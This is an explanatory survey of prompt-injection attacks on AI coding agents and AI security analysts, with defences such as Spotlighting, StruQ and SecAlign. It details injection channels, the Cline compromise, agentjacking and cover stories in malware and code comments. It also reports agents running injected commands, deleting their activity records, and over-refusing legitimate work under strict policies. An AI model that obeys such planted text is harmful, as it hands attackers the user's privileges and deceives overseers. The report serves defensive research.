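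Good records of where data came from or when it was collected could also make certificates more useful. The bound only requires that each thing an attacker changes affects only one model. If a developer put all the text from one website into the same part of the training data, 250 poisoned pages on that site would count as one change. The attacker would then have to poison many different sites, which comment sections make possible. Wang and Feizi describe a related method, Temporal Aggregation, which divides data by collection date. Its certificates cover attacks that start late enough or are short enough. Both approaches depend on records that the attacker can't forge.

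## Prompt injection against coding agents

A coding agent can read malicious instructions while it works, even if its model was trained on clean data. In a single task it may open dozens of files, look up a bug report, run tests and install a package, and outsiders can write to most of these sources. The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's permissions when it reads the text.

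### Where outsiders' text gets in

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the agent can usually do while reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including instruction files | The repository's owner and anyone whose changes the owner accepts | Run commands as the developer |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, almost anyone with an account | Use the credentials of an automated job, or the permissions of the person who asked for a review |
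| Error reports | Anyone who copies a public key from the company's website | Run commands as the developer |
| Test output and messages from running services | Whoever controls the service or the tests | Run commands as the developer |
| Package pages | The package's publisher | Install and run code as the developer |
| Add-on instructions | The add-on's publisher | Use any other tool the agent has |

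Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are an especially direct channel for prompt injection, because developers want agents to follow them. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder in October, with instructions to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not work out how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

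Add-ons give an agent extra tools, each with a description that helps the model decide when to use it. Users normally don't see these descriptions. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), malicious instructions in a description can take effect before the agent has called the tool. Microsoft (2025) warns that when an add-on runs on its publisher's server, the publisher can change the description later, so checking it once is not enough.

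Package pages are harder for a stranger to edit without taking over the package. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, that exposed more than 1,500 packages to attackers. But anyone who controls a package also controls its code, and may not need prompt injection once an agent has installed it.

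### The attack on Cline's users

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up an automated job in which Claude sorted new issues, the bug reports and requests posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude had permission to run commands when it read the title. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands in that job.

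The job could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly releases. A cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could alter the cached files and wait for the release job, which held the publishing credentials, to use them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He made the flaw public on 9 February in *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). Claude had run the injected command in every test on a copy of the repository.

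Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but automated systems also download packages, so the number of developers affected may be lower.

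The damage was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Cline found no evidence that anyone had taken user data, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

The attack probably began with a prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, and calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker spotted Khan's test and used the same weakness to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the weakness.

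Other projects have let strangers' text reach agents with valuable credentials. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes demonstrations from April 2026 in which text in a pull request title, an issue or a comment led agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal secret keys or access tokens. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) combined an injection in the job that labels issues for Codex with other flaws to target Codex's releases.

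### Three demonstrations

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an injection that researchers demonstrated in July 2026 in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and reviewing code. They put it in a hidden comment in a pull request's description, where a human reviewer would not see it on the page but an agent helping with the review would read it. The agent worked with the reviewer's permissions, so it could reach sensitive data that the person who wrote the comment could not. This made the agent a confused deputy of the kind David C describes. Microsoft's software marks some outside text as untrusted before passing it to an agent, but one of its tools left out the mark. Adding it should help, but only if the model acts on it.

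In June, the company Tenet Security demonstrated "agentjacking", an attack that an outsider can carry out without an account. Many websites use a service called Sentry to collect error reports. Each site's public code includes a key that lets browsers send reports but not read them, and Sentry considers the key safe to publish. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that an attacker can use the key to send a fake report resembling Sentry's advice on fixing errors. When a developer asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent may run the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges.

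Publishing the key was reasonable when only people read the reports, because a false report might waste a programmer's time but could not run anything. Once an agent was connected to Sentry, anyone with the key could do much more harm with a false report, without any change to the key or to Sentry.

Muncaster reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but does not make clear whether this is a share of attempts or of targets. The scale of the test is also uncertain. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts more than 100 agents that acted on its reports in controlled testing, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) counts more than 100 companies. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. These organisations could receive a fake report, but some may not have connected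 an agent to Sentry. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its test code did run at real organisations.

Sentry responded by adding a content filter. A filter at Sentry can't protect an agent from fake advice that arrives through some other service.

The third demonstration, by Mozilla's 0DIN security team, used a GitHub repository with no malicious code in it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* that the team stored the attack in a DNS record. DNS is the internet's directory of domain names, and a domain's owner can publish text in it. Claude Code ran the attack while trying to fix an error, opening a connection through which an attacker could control the developer's computer. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) adds that this could expose the developer's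 credentials.

A developer who inspected every file in that repository before starting the agent would have found nothing malicious. The owner of a DNS record can also change it at any time, so a repository that was safe to work on may become unsafe within hours.

### Plugin4Shell was not a prompt injection

In September 2026, researchers at Air Security published Plugin4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run code on developers' machines. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The flaw didn't involve misleading a model, though news reports often group it with prompt injection attacks.

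Coding agents install plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace ties each plugin to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, to stop the plugin's owner from swapping in malicious code after a review. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that they had received it. A plugin's owner could therefore make an agent install different code while the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version.

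The attack did not depend on the model reading suspicious instructions, so training the model to ignore them would not have prevented it, and an injection detector would have had nothing to flag. The fix was one extra line of ordinary code that compares the installed version with the approved one and stops if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September. Microsoft had not, and Google said it would leave the Gemini CLI unfixed because it was retiring the product.

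The same check would not have stopped the Azure DevOps injection, because the description reached the agent exactly as the attacker wrote it. A company that fixes only one of these problems is still exposed to the other.

Some repository files also cause harm without a model reading them. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that planted commands in the settings files of seven tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and the code editor VS Code. These commands can run automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs packages. An AGENTS.md file, by contrast, has an effect only if a model reads it and acts on it. A defender therefore needs to know whether a program or a model processes each file.

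### Instructions in test failures

The incidents show that injections can work, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people rarely publicise failed attempts. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how often injections succeed through one channel, the messages a program produces while an agent tests it.

Different teams or companies often build the parts of a large program. In the experiment, an agent had to repair a failing test in a small to-do-list application. The attacker controlled the application's backend (the part that stores data and answers requests) but had no access to the agent's computer. When the test failed, the backend returned an error message that presented the attacker's request as a step towards fixing the failure. The agent couldn't just ignore such messages because it needed them to find out what was wrong.

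Fu and colleagues tested attacks with ten goals, including stealing login keys, installing an untrusted package, deleting the agent's activity records and trapping it in a long series of retries. They used fake credentials and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the action. They tried each goal 15 times for every combination of five models and four programming languages, and 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%) succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini resisted best but still carried out 86.3% of the attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out 99.0%. All five models were older or smaller than the best ones available by October 2026, so newer models might do better.

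A normal repair used between 3,700 and 9,500 tokens, depending on the model, but a repair in which an attack made the agent retry 100 times used between 2.7 million and 45 million.

Where the text appeared made a large difference. For three of the goals, Fu and colleagues put exactly the same words in a project document, a log and a live error message, and told the agent to read them in each case. The table shows the share of 45 attempts that succeeded:

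| Location of the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A test that plants injections only in documents could therefore make an agent look far safer than it is. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Fu and colleagues wrote the injected text to sound like a message from a testing program, which would look out of place in a document. An attacker targeting documents would word the text differently and might succeed more than 2.2% of the time.

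The trials above used a simple research agent. In commercial agents, the models carried out fewer of the attacks, but still more than half. GPT-5.4-mini carried out 84.7% in the research agent and 61.3% in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 98.0% in the research agent and 58.7% in Claude Code. Both commercial agents deleted the activity records every time, but never loosened file permissions or added the attacker's login key.

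Some of that resistance apparently depended on how the requests were worded. When Fu and colleagues reworded the requests for the three goals that the products had resisted most, without changing the goals, success rates rose from 0–13.3% to 33.3–73.3%. An attacker who can try several versions would soon discover that rewording helps.

### Two warnings

Adding a warning to the agent's system prompt is a defence that requires no retraining or new software. Tenet found that agents ran its command even when their prompts included an instruction to ignore untrusted data. Fu and colleagues measured the effect of two warnings.

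The first was a general warning that test failures and tool results might contain misleading or unsafe instructions and that the agent should reject harmful ones. The second was a strict policy that banned particular kinds of action, such as reading secrets, changing permissions, deleting records or retrying a fixed number of times, whatever the reason given.

They also paired each attack with a legitimate request that arrived in the same way. For example, the counterpart to installing an untrusted package was installing one that the project needed. Each percentage in the table is a share of 150 trials:

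| Model | Warning | Attacks obeyed | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strict | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Strict | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had obeyed 98.0% of the attacks without it. GPT-5.4-mini, which had obeyed 84.7% without a warning, seems to have benefited more. But much of that improvement came from refusing to install packages. With the warning, it never installed the attacker's package or the legitimate one.

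The strict policy stopped most attacks, but it also stopped the models from doing some of their work. It worked best against the long series of retries, because the number of retries made the attack recognisable. Both models refused the attacker's 100 retries every time and still completed the legitimate counterpart, a single repair, every time. Requests to read a network setting or add a login key look much the same whether they are honest or malicious, and the policy blocked both kinds.

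In two cases, GPT-5.4-mini complied with the attack more often than with the matching legitimate request. Under the strict policy, it deleted its activity records for the attacker in 53.3% of trials but never deleted out-of-date temporary files when legitimately asked to. It loosened file permissions in 60.0% of the attacks and 13.3% of the legitimate requests. The paired requests differed in wording and detail, so these results don't prove that the model is more likely to comply with a request because it is malicious. They do show that a policy with a low overall attack success rate can still fail badly on particular actions.

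The 6.0% attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an average over ten goals, eight of which never succeeded. The other two were loosening permissions, which succeeded 20.0% of the time, and installing the untrusted package, which succeeded 40.0% of the time. An attacker would concentrate on those two. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried the package twice would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). Fu and colleagues also wrote the policy knowing which attacks they would test, and did not rewrite the attacks to get around it, so the policy could do worse against a new attack.

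Refusals would probably disrupt ordinary work less than the table suggests, because the researchers chose legitimate requests that resembled attacks. Most programming doesn't involve login keys or file permissions. A cautious company might also want some of the refusals. One of the legitimate requests was to add a key that would let an automated system log in, and an agent arguably shouldn't do that just because the instruction appears in an error message. The agent couldn't check with a person during the experiment, so it could only comply or refuse.

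Fu and colleagues suggest basing the decision on the message's sender as well as the action. A backend can legitimately report that its own data is missing, but it has no authority over a developer's login keys. They did not build or test such a system, which would have to record each message's source and check the agent's actions outside the model.

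## Prompt injection against AI used to analyse logs, malware and code

Fu and colleagues suggest that a coding agent should consider who sent a message before acting on it. This check helps less in security work, where the sender is often the attacker and the analyst has to study the message.

Even text written only to mislead the AI system is worth keeping. If an attacker adds a note to a malicious web request saying that the request is an authorised test, the note suggests that they expect an AI system to read the log. Deleting the whole record would be worse than deleting only the note, because attackers could then hide any intrusion by adding such a note.

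### From a request to a log to a model

Besides web requests and attempted usernames, attackers can put text in email headers, such as the subject line, and in DNS logs, which record the domain names that computers look up.

Security software collects these records in one place. An AI assistant then retrieves a batch and pastes it into a model's input, often as a plain list of field names and values.

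Pandey and Bhujang measured what happens when those fields contain a message to the model. For each test they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing, and added a message to one field of each malicious entry. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four types of message, with these success rates when there was no defence:

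| Type of message | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority, such as posing as an administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Fake formatting that imitates the end of the log and a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct commands, the best-known kind of injection, almost always failed. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator based on earlier research, which predicted that these commands would make the model mislabel 92% of attacks, but the real figure was zero. A company that tested its assistant only with well-known commands could therefore conclude that it was safe, even though a false claim of authority would fool it two times in three.

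Summaries were the weakest point, probably because a model writing one has to decide what to include and how strongly to word it. Fake formatting led the model to leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act, but almost none of the summaries had an explicit benign label. Software that checked summaries only for that label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

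Pandey and Bhujang then tried three defences. One marked each field as untrusted data. The other two added something to that marking, either a filter that replaced suspicious phrases or a fixed set of permitted answers. The average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But the average includes the two types of message that mostly failed, and an attacker would choose one that works. The next table gives the success rate of the best message type for each task:

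| Defence | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

False claims of authority succeeded more often when the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers. They led to a benign label 15% of the time when the fields were only marked, and 33% when the answers were also restricted. Restricting the answers limits what the model can write, but it doesn't stop a false claim from influencing which answer it chooses.

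These results come from one model and artificial logs, and the attackers did not revise messages that failed. Pandey and Bhujang report only attack success, so it is unclear whether the defences made the model wrongly flag more of the 80 harmless entries in each test.

### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Malware authors have started to include instructions for AI systems too. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly documented example, which someone uploaded anonymously to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained text telling an AI model to forget all earlier instructions and report that no malware was found. Check Point tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the command. The program seemed unfinished, since it collected data but only printed it to the screen instead of sending it to anyone.

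A year later, a more capable program used a subtler method. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* analyses Mac malware that can steal passwords and browser data and give an attacker remote control. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned attacks. The file contains 38 fake system messages, formatted to look as if they came from the analyst's software. They report problems such as a full disk, a lack of memory and an expired session.

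The messages seem designed to make an AI analyst give up, cut its work short or refuse to continue, rather than call the file safe. SentinelLABS doesn't report testing whether they work. Even if they do, the harm depends on how the system handles an unfinished analysis. Sending it to a person takes some extra time, but the malware gets through if the system treats the analysis as "nothing found".

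SentinelLABS also mentions malicious code containing a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. The company advises developers of AI analysis tools to treat everything in a sample as hostile and be ready to withhold some of it from the model entirely.

### A cover story for malware

Neither of these reports shows how well a carefully written message might work. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this on real malware in *ALIBI*. They added text to each file that described the file as part of a legitimate security product and gave innocent explanations for its suspicious features. The added text never ran, and the malicious code stayed the same. The models received information extracted from the file, such as its strings and the system functions it used, and classified the file as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious.

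Gemini 2.5 Pro originally classified 35 of the 50 Windows files as malicious. With the cover story, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign. Direct commands changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 classified any of the 35 files as benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 71.4% of them less severe than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 42.9%. The attack may not have caused all of these milder verdicts. Choi and colleagues chose the files by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other models might have rated some of them only suspicious without the attack.

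The cover story worked best when it explained what the program did. In an earlier test, describing the file as an academic sample changed 40.0% of Gemini's malicious verdicts to benign, and describing it as an authorised security test changed 51.4%. Describing it as a security product running a self-test changed 82.9%, since real security products also monitor other programs and keep themselves running. A similar story fitted less well on 40 Linux files, many of which resembled malware for internet-connected devices, and Gemini classified 16 of them as benign.

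Choi and colleagues then warned Gemini that text in a file is under the attacker's control and that it should verify any claims the file makes about itself. In a new run, the number of benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 without the warning to 15 with it. They recommend having ordinary software check such claims before they reach the model, for example by looking for a valid digital signature from the company the file names, but they did not test this defence. They used only malicious files, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning would lead Gemini to wrongly flag genuine security products.

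### When several tools repeat the same lie

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does, usually without its source code. Analysts use tools such as Ghidra, which can list the text in a program and reconstruct approximate source code. An AI agent can run these tools itself, so a message in the program may affect what the agent does next as well as what it reports.

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) planted instructions in 20 test programs and gave two models the text extracted from them. The models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, and never for clean versions of the programs. Presenting the text explicitly as data reduced the unsafe proposals to 15 of 40. Software outside the model then blocked all 15 while allowing all 40 of the analyst's legitimate requests. In a later test with real analysis tools, the planted instructions led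 to no unsafe proposals, so the 35 of 40 result may not carry over to working systems.

Santos-Grueiro also studied false evidence that contains no instructions. For example, an attacker might put the name of a password-stealing function in a program that has no such function. The name may then appear in the list of strings, in the reconstructed code and in an automatic summary. An AI agent can mistake these for three independent pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same text.

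A rule that counted supporting records accepted 23 of 40 false claims. When the software instead counted all records with the same origin as one, it accepted no false claims and still accepted all 40 true ones. In the test with real tools, the counting rule accepted all 32 false claims when the reports combined the output of three tools. In a smaller set of eight programs, it accepted none of the false claims based on a single tool. Adding tools can therefore make a conclusion look better supported than it is. Grouping records by origin prevents this only if the system keeps reliable records of where each piece of evidence came from.

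Another defence is to screen a tool's output for injections. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested this on 20 programs whose hidden text made an agent describe a completely different program. The text imitated the markers that separate roles in a model's input. A simple pattern search for the angle brackets in those markers found nothing once the researchers replaced them with square brackets. The altered attacks still worked on 8 of the 20 programs with one model and 10 of the 20 with another.

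Crawford and McClure also trained a small classifier, which recognised the attack in all 20 programs, with either kind of bracket, when it read the list of strings. It did worse on reconstructed code, flagging 15 of 24 functions that contained an injection. They then had a program revise the attacks to fool the agent and the classifier at the same time. The revised attacks fooled both for all 20 programs when the classifier read only the list of strings, and for 13 of 20 when it read the reconstructed code. The attacker in this test could see the probabilities both models calculated, which someone attacking a commercial service normally could not.

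### Misleading comments in audited code

Comments in source code are notes for people, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. An attacker could add one claiming that the security team has already approved a dangerous line. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) ran 14,012 evaluations across eight models to test whether such comments deceive AI reviewers.

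Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of code with one security flaw each, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. The table shows how many flaws each model found without comments and with comments written to hide the flaw. The last two columns count the flaws that only one of the two versions revealed:

| Model | Found, no comments | Found, misleading comments | Found only without them | Found only with them |
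|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

If the comments made no difference, each flaw in the last two columns would be equally likely to fall in either one. DeepSeek Chat had the most uneven split, five to one, but chance alone would split six flaws at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. So none of the eight results is statistically significant. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments that cited invented reviewers or real security standards, and they did no better on the 30 samples tested.

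The study could have missed a small effect. If comments had made a model miss five more flaws and find no new ones, the result would have fallen just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The scoring may also have hidden some failures. An answer counted as finding the flaw if it contained certain keywords, so a model that repeated a comment's claim that there was no flaw could get credit for finding it. Thornton checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments and found one case of this.

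Thornton tested four defences on four of the models, and also counted how many of 57 earlier misses each one recovered:

| Defence | Flaws found | Earlier misses recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Review with and without comments, then combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Give the model a static analysis tool's findings to check | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |

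Static analysis tools look for known kinds of flaw without running the code. Giving the model their findings worked best, but Thornton had made sure that such tools could detect every flaw in the test. The benefit would probably be smaller for flaws that the tools miss.

Thornton advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0% without them. But Claude's rose from 94.0% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%, so the case against removing comments is weak.

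### Why another study found the opposite

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which is unrelated to the malware study of the same name, used only code comments to make four AI detectors miss flaws. It tested them on 125 pieces of code in which a missing check could crash the program. The comments hid between 91.2% and 100% of the flaws that each detector had found before the attack.

Thornton's comments were fixed in advance, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru had a model read each detector's explanation, write a comment to counter it, and revise the comment if it failed. The attacker could try ten styles of comment and revise each up to five times, for at most 60 attempts per flaw. About ten attempts were enough to hide more than half the flaws from every detector.

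Revision can explain only part of the difference, because even a first attempt with a one-line note worked 32% of the time. The detectors also used smaller or older models than the best ones in Thornton's study, and the flaws may have been easier to explain away. Whether a missing check is dangerous can depend on code in another file, so a comment can claim that the other file makes it safe, and the detector may be unable to verify the claim.

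One of the detectors had several AI agents debate each possible flaw, with one agent defending the code. That agent sometimes used the attacker's false comment as its argument, and the detector missed every flaw when it was under attack.

Telling the detectors to distrust comments gave little protection and sometimes made the attack more successful. Reviewing a copy of the code without comments first, in a separate step, worked much better. Removing only the comments that the visible code could not confirm also worked much better, and would keep some of the useful information that is lost when every comment is removed.

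A proposed change also comes with a title and description, which the attacker can revise in the same way. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment in which Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers by repeatedly refining the title and description. Crude versions could backfire by making the reviewer suspicious. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) points out that attackers can practise on publicly visible review settings before the real reviewer gets its only chance to catch them.

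In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs other people's code on its network, found scripts in which attackers had put thousands of lines of notes telling AI systems that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested similar notes on seven models, using 100 malicious or abusive scripts. With 20 notes, detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000, another model's detection rate rose to 91%, apparently because so much repetition looked suspicious.

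Cloudflare concludes that notes work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. The models caught 53.3% of the malicious scripts in such files, compared with 67.3% when there were no notes. But these files are usually large, and large files were hard to judge with or without notes. The models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12–18% of those over three megabytes. File size may therefore explain much of the difference, and hiding malicious code among harmless code may help an attacker more than adding a persuasive comment.

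### Friendly Fire

Most of these attacks try to make the AI reach a wrong verdict, but one called Friendly Fire takes over the reviewer's computer. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, published it in July 2026. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf altered a copy of an open-source library and asked Claude Code and Codex to test its security. The library's documentation recommended what looked like a routine security check. When the agents ran the check, it started a program that the attacker had supplied.

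The documentation contained no obvious command to do anything harmful, and running a security check fitted the user's request. By contrast, when a real library's maintainer had earlier added a blunt instruction to delete code, Claude Code recognised and refused it, although some other agents did not. The researchers designed Friendly Fire for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 ran the program even after noticing that it did not match its supposed source code.

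According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack works when the agents can approve their own commands. In the modes tested, an automatic permission check flags commands that need a person's approval, and it did not flag the one used in the attack. AI Now says it repeated the attack successfully many times, but it gives no success rate, so the result shows that the attack can work, not how often it would.

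AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although their policies for reporting security flaws don't cover it. AI Now's account includes no reply from either company.

AI Now uses the result to argue against government and industry plans to speed up the use of AI for cyber defence, including a White House executive order from June 2026. An agent needs access to code and computers to find flaws, and an attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access. The institute thinks developers cannot fix this within the model. It advises organisations with safety-critical systems not to let any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It also considers human approval unreliable, because people who have to approve many commands stop reading them carefully.

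The demonstration supports the warning about access better than it supports the broader case against AI for defence. AI Now did not compare the risk with the value of the flaws such agents find, and it tested agents that could run code on the computer where they were installed. The institute points out that attackers may be able to escape an isolated environment and that researchers have found flaws in Claude Code's own isolation, but Friendly Fire did not include an escape.

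### Missed threats, false alarms and hijacked agents

Whether an AI analyst is worth using depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check an alert, which costs $15, and a missed intrusion costs $150,000 on average. Checking an alert is then worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion is above 1 in 10,000, so it makes sense to tolerate many false alarms. But a company with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 200 people to check them all, which is why it would want an AI system to discard some.

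An attacker's text does the most harm when it gets an alert discarded without anyone looking at it. If a company checks every file rated suspicious or worse, lowering a verdict from malicious to suspicious may only cause a delay, but if it checks only files rated malicious, it will miss the threat.

If an AI system misses a threat, the company is usually no worse off than if it had never used the system, provided it has kept its other checks. But a hijacked agent can do new damage. Even if a company rejects a library after a security review, the agent could already have run the attacker's program by then.

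If each review is worth $50 to the company and a hijacking costs $500,000, the reviews stop being worthwhile once more than one in 10,000 leads to a hijacking. The company can't easily tell whether it is below that limit, because nobody knows how many libraries contain such attacks. It can reduce the cost of a hijacking by running the agent on a disposable computer with no passwords or access to other systems. If that cut the cost to $5,000, the reviews would be worthwhile as long as fewer than one in 100 led to a hijacking.

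## Teaching models to ignore instructions in untrusted text

Running an agent on a disposable computer limits the damage from a hijacking, but a company can also make hijackings rarer by using a model that resists injected instructions. Developers have tried to produce this resistance by changing the prompt or how they train the model. Most published methods work well against familiar injections but badly against an attacker who adapts.

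### Changing the prompt

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, separates the user's instructions from outside text with special markers and tells the model which part to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Neither method requires training, so a company can use either with a model it can't modify.

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while reading data that may contain injections. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, but a program that searched for injections to beat each defence succeeded in more than 95% for both. People in a competition to break the defences found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

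A common trick was to present the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request does not protect against this, because the agent carries out the attacker's task in order to fulfil that request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them. The general warning that Fu and colleagues gave to coding agents had a similar weakness.

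### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ, published in 2024, trains models to distinguish the user's instruction from outside text. The application puts each in its own section of the model's input. Ordinary software assembles the sections and can keep the real section markers out of the outside text, but an attacker can still write something that resembles them.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data section. The target answer responds only to the user. If x is the whole input and y₊ is the right answer, training minimises

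−log P(y₊ | x)

which reaches zero when the model is certain to give the right answer.

*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five well-known types of injection on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The injections told the model to output the address of a phishing site. Without a defence, the most successful type worked on 71–100% of test examples, depending on the model. After StruQ training, the figure was 7–39%. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against StruQ. The attacker succeeded in every case they tried, usually by imitating a system prompt.

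### Learning from right and wrong answers

SecAlign trains a model with both a right answer to imitate and a wrong one to avoid. The developer takes two ordinary requests from a public dataset and hides the second in the data that belongs to the first. The original model's answer to the first request becomes the right answer, y₊, and its answer to the second becomes the wrong one, y₋, so nobody has to write either by hand.

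Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of answers. It minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely than it was in the original model and the wrong answer becomes less likely.

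In the phishing test, SecAlign cut the success rate of all five types of injection to 0.4% or less. The reported success rate of attacks against Meta SecAlign, a later version for agents, was 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96% with their search program.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped create StruQ and SecAlign, repeated the comparison on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. They gave the attacker up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks. The attacker succeeded on 65 tasks against the original model and 63 against the version with Meta SecAlign's training, so the training made almost no difference.

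### Ranking sources by authority

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore every instruction in the data section. This suits an assistant that summarises web pages, but a coding agent is supposed to follow the instructions in AGENTS.md.

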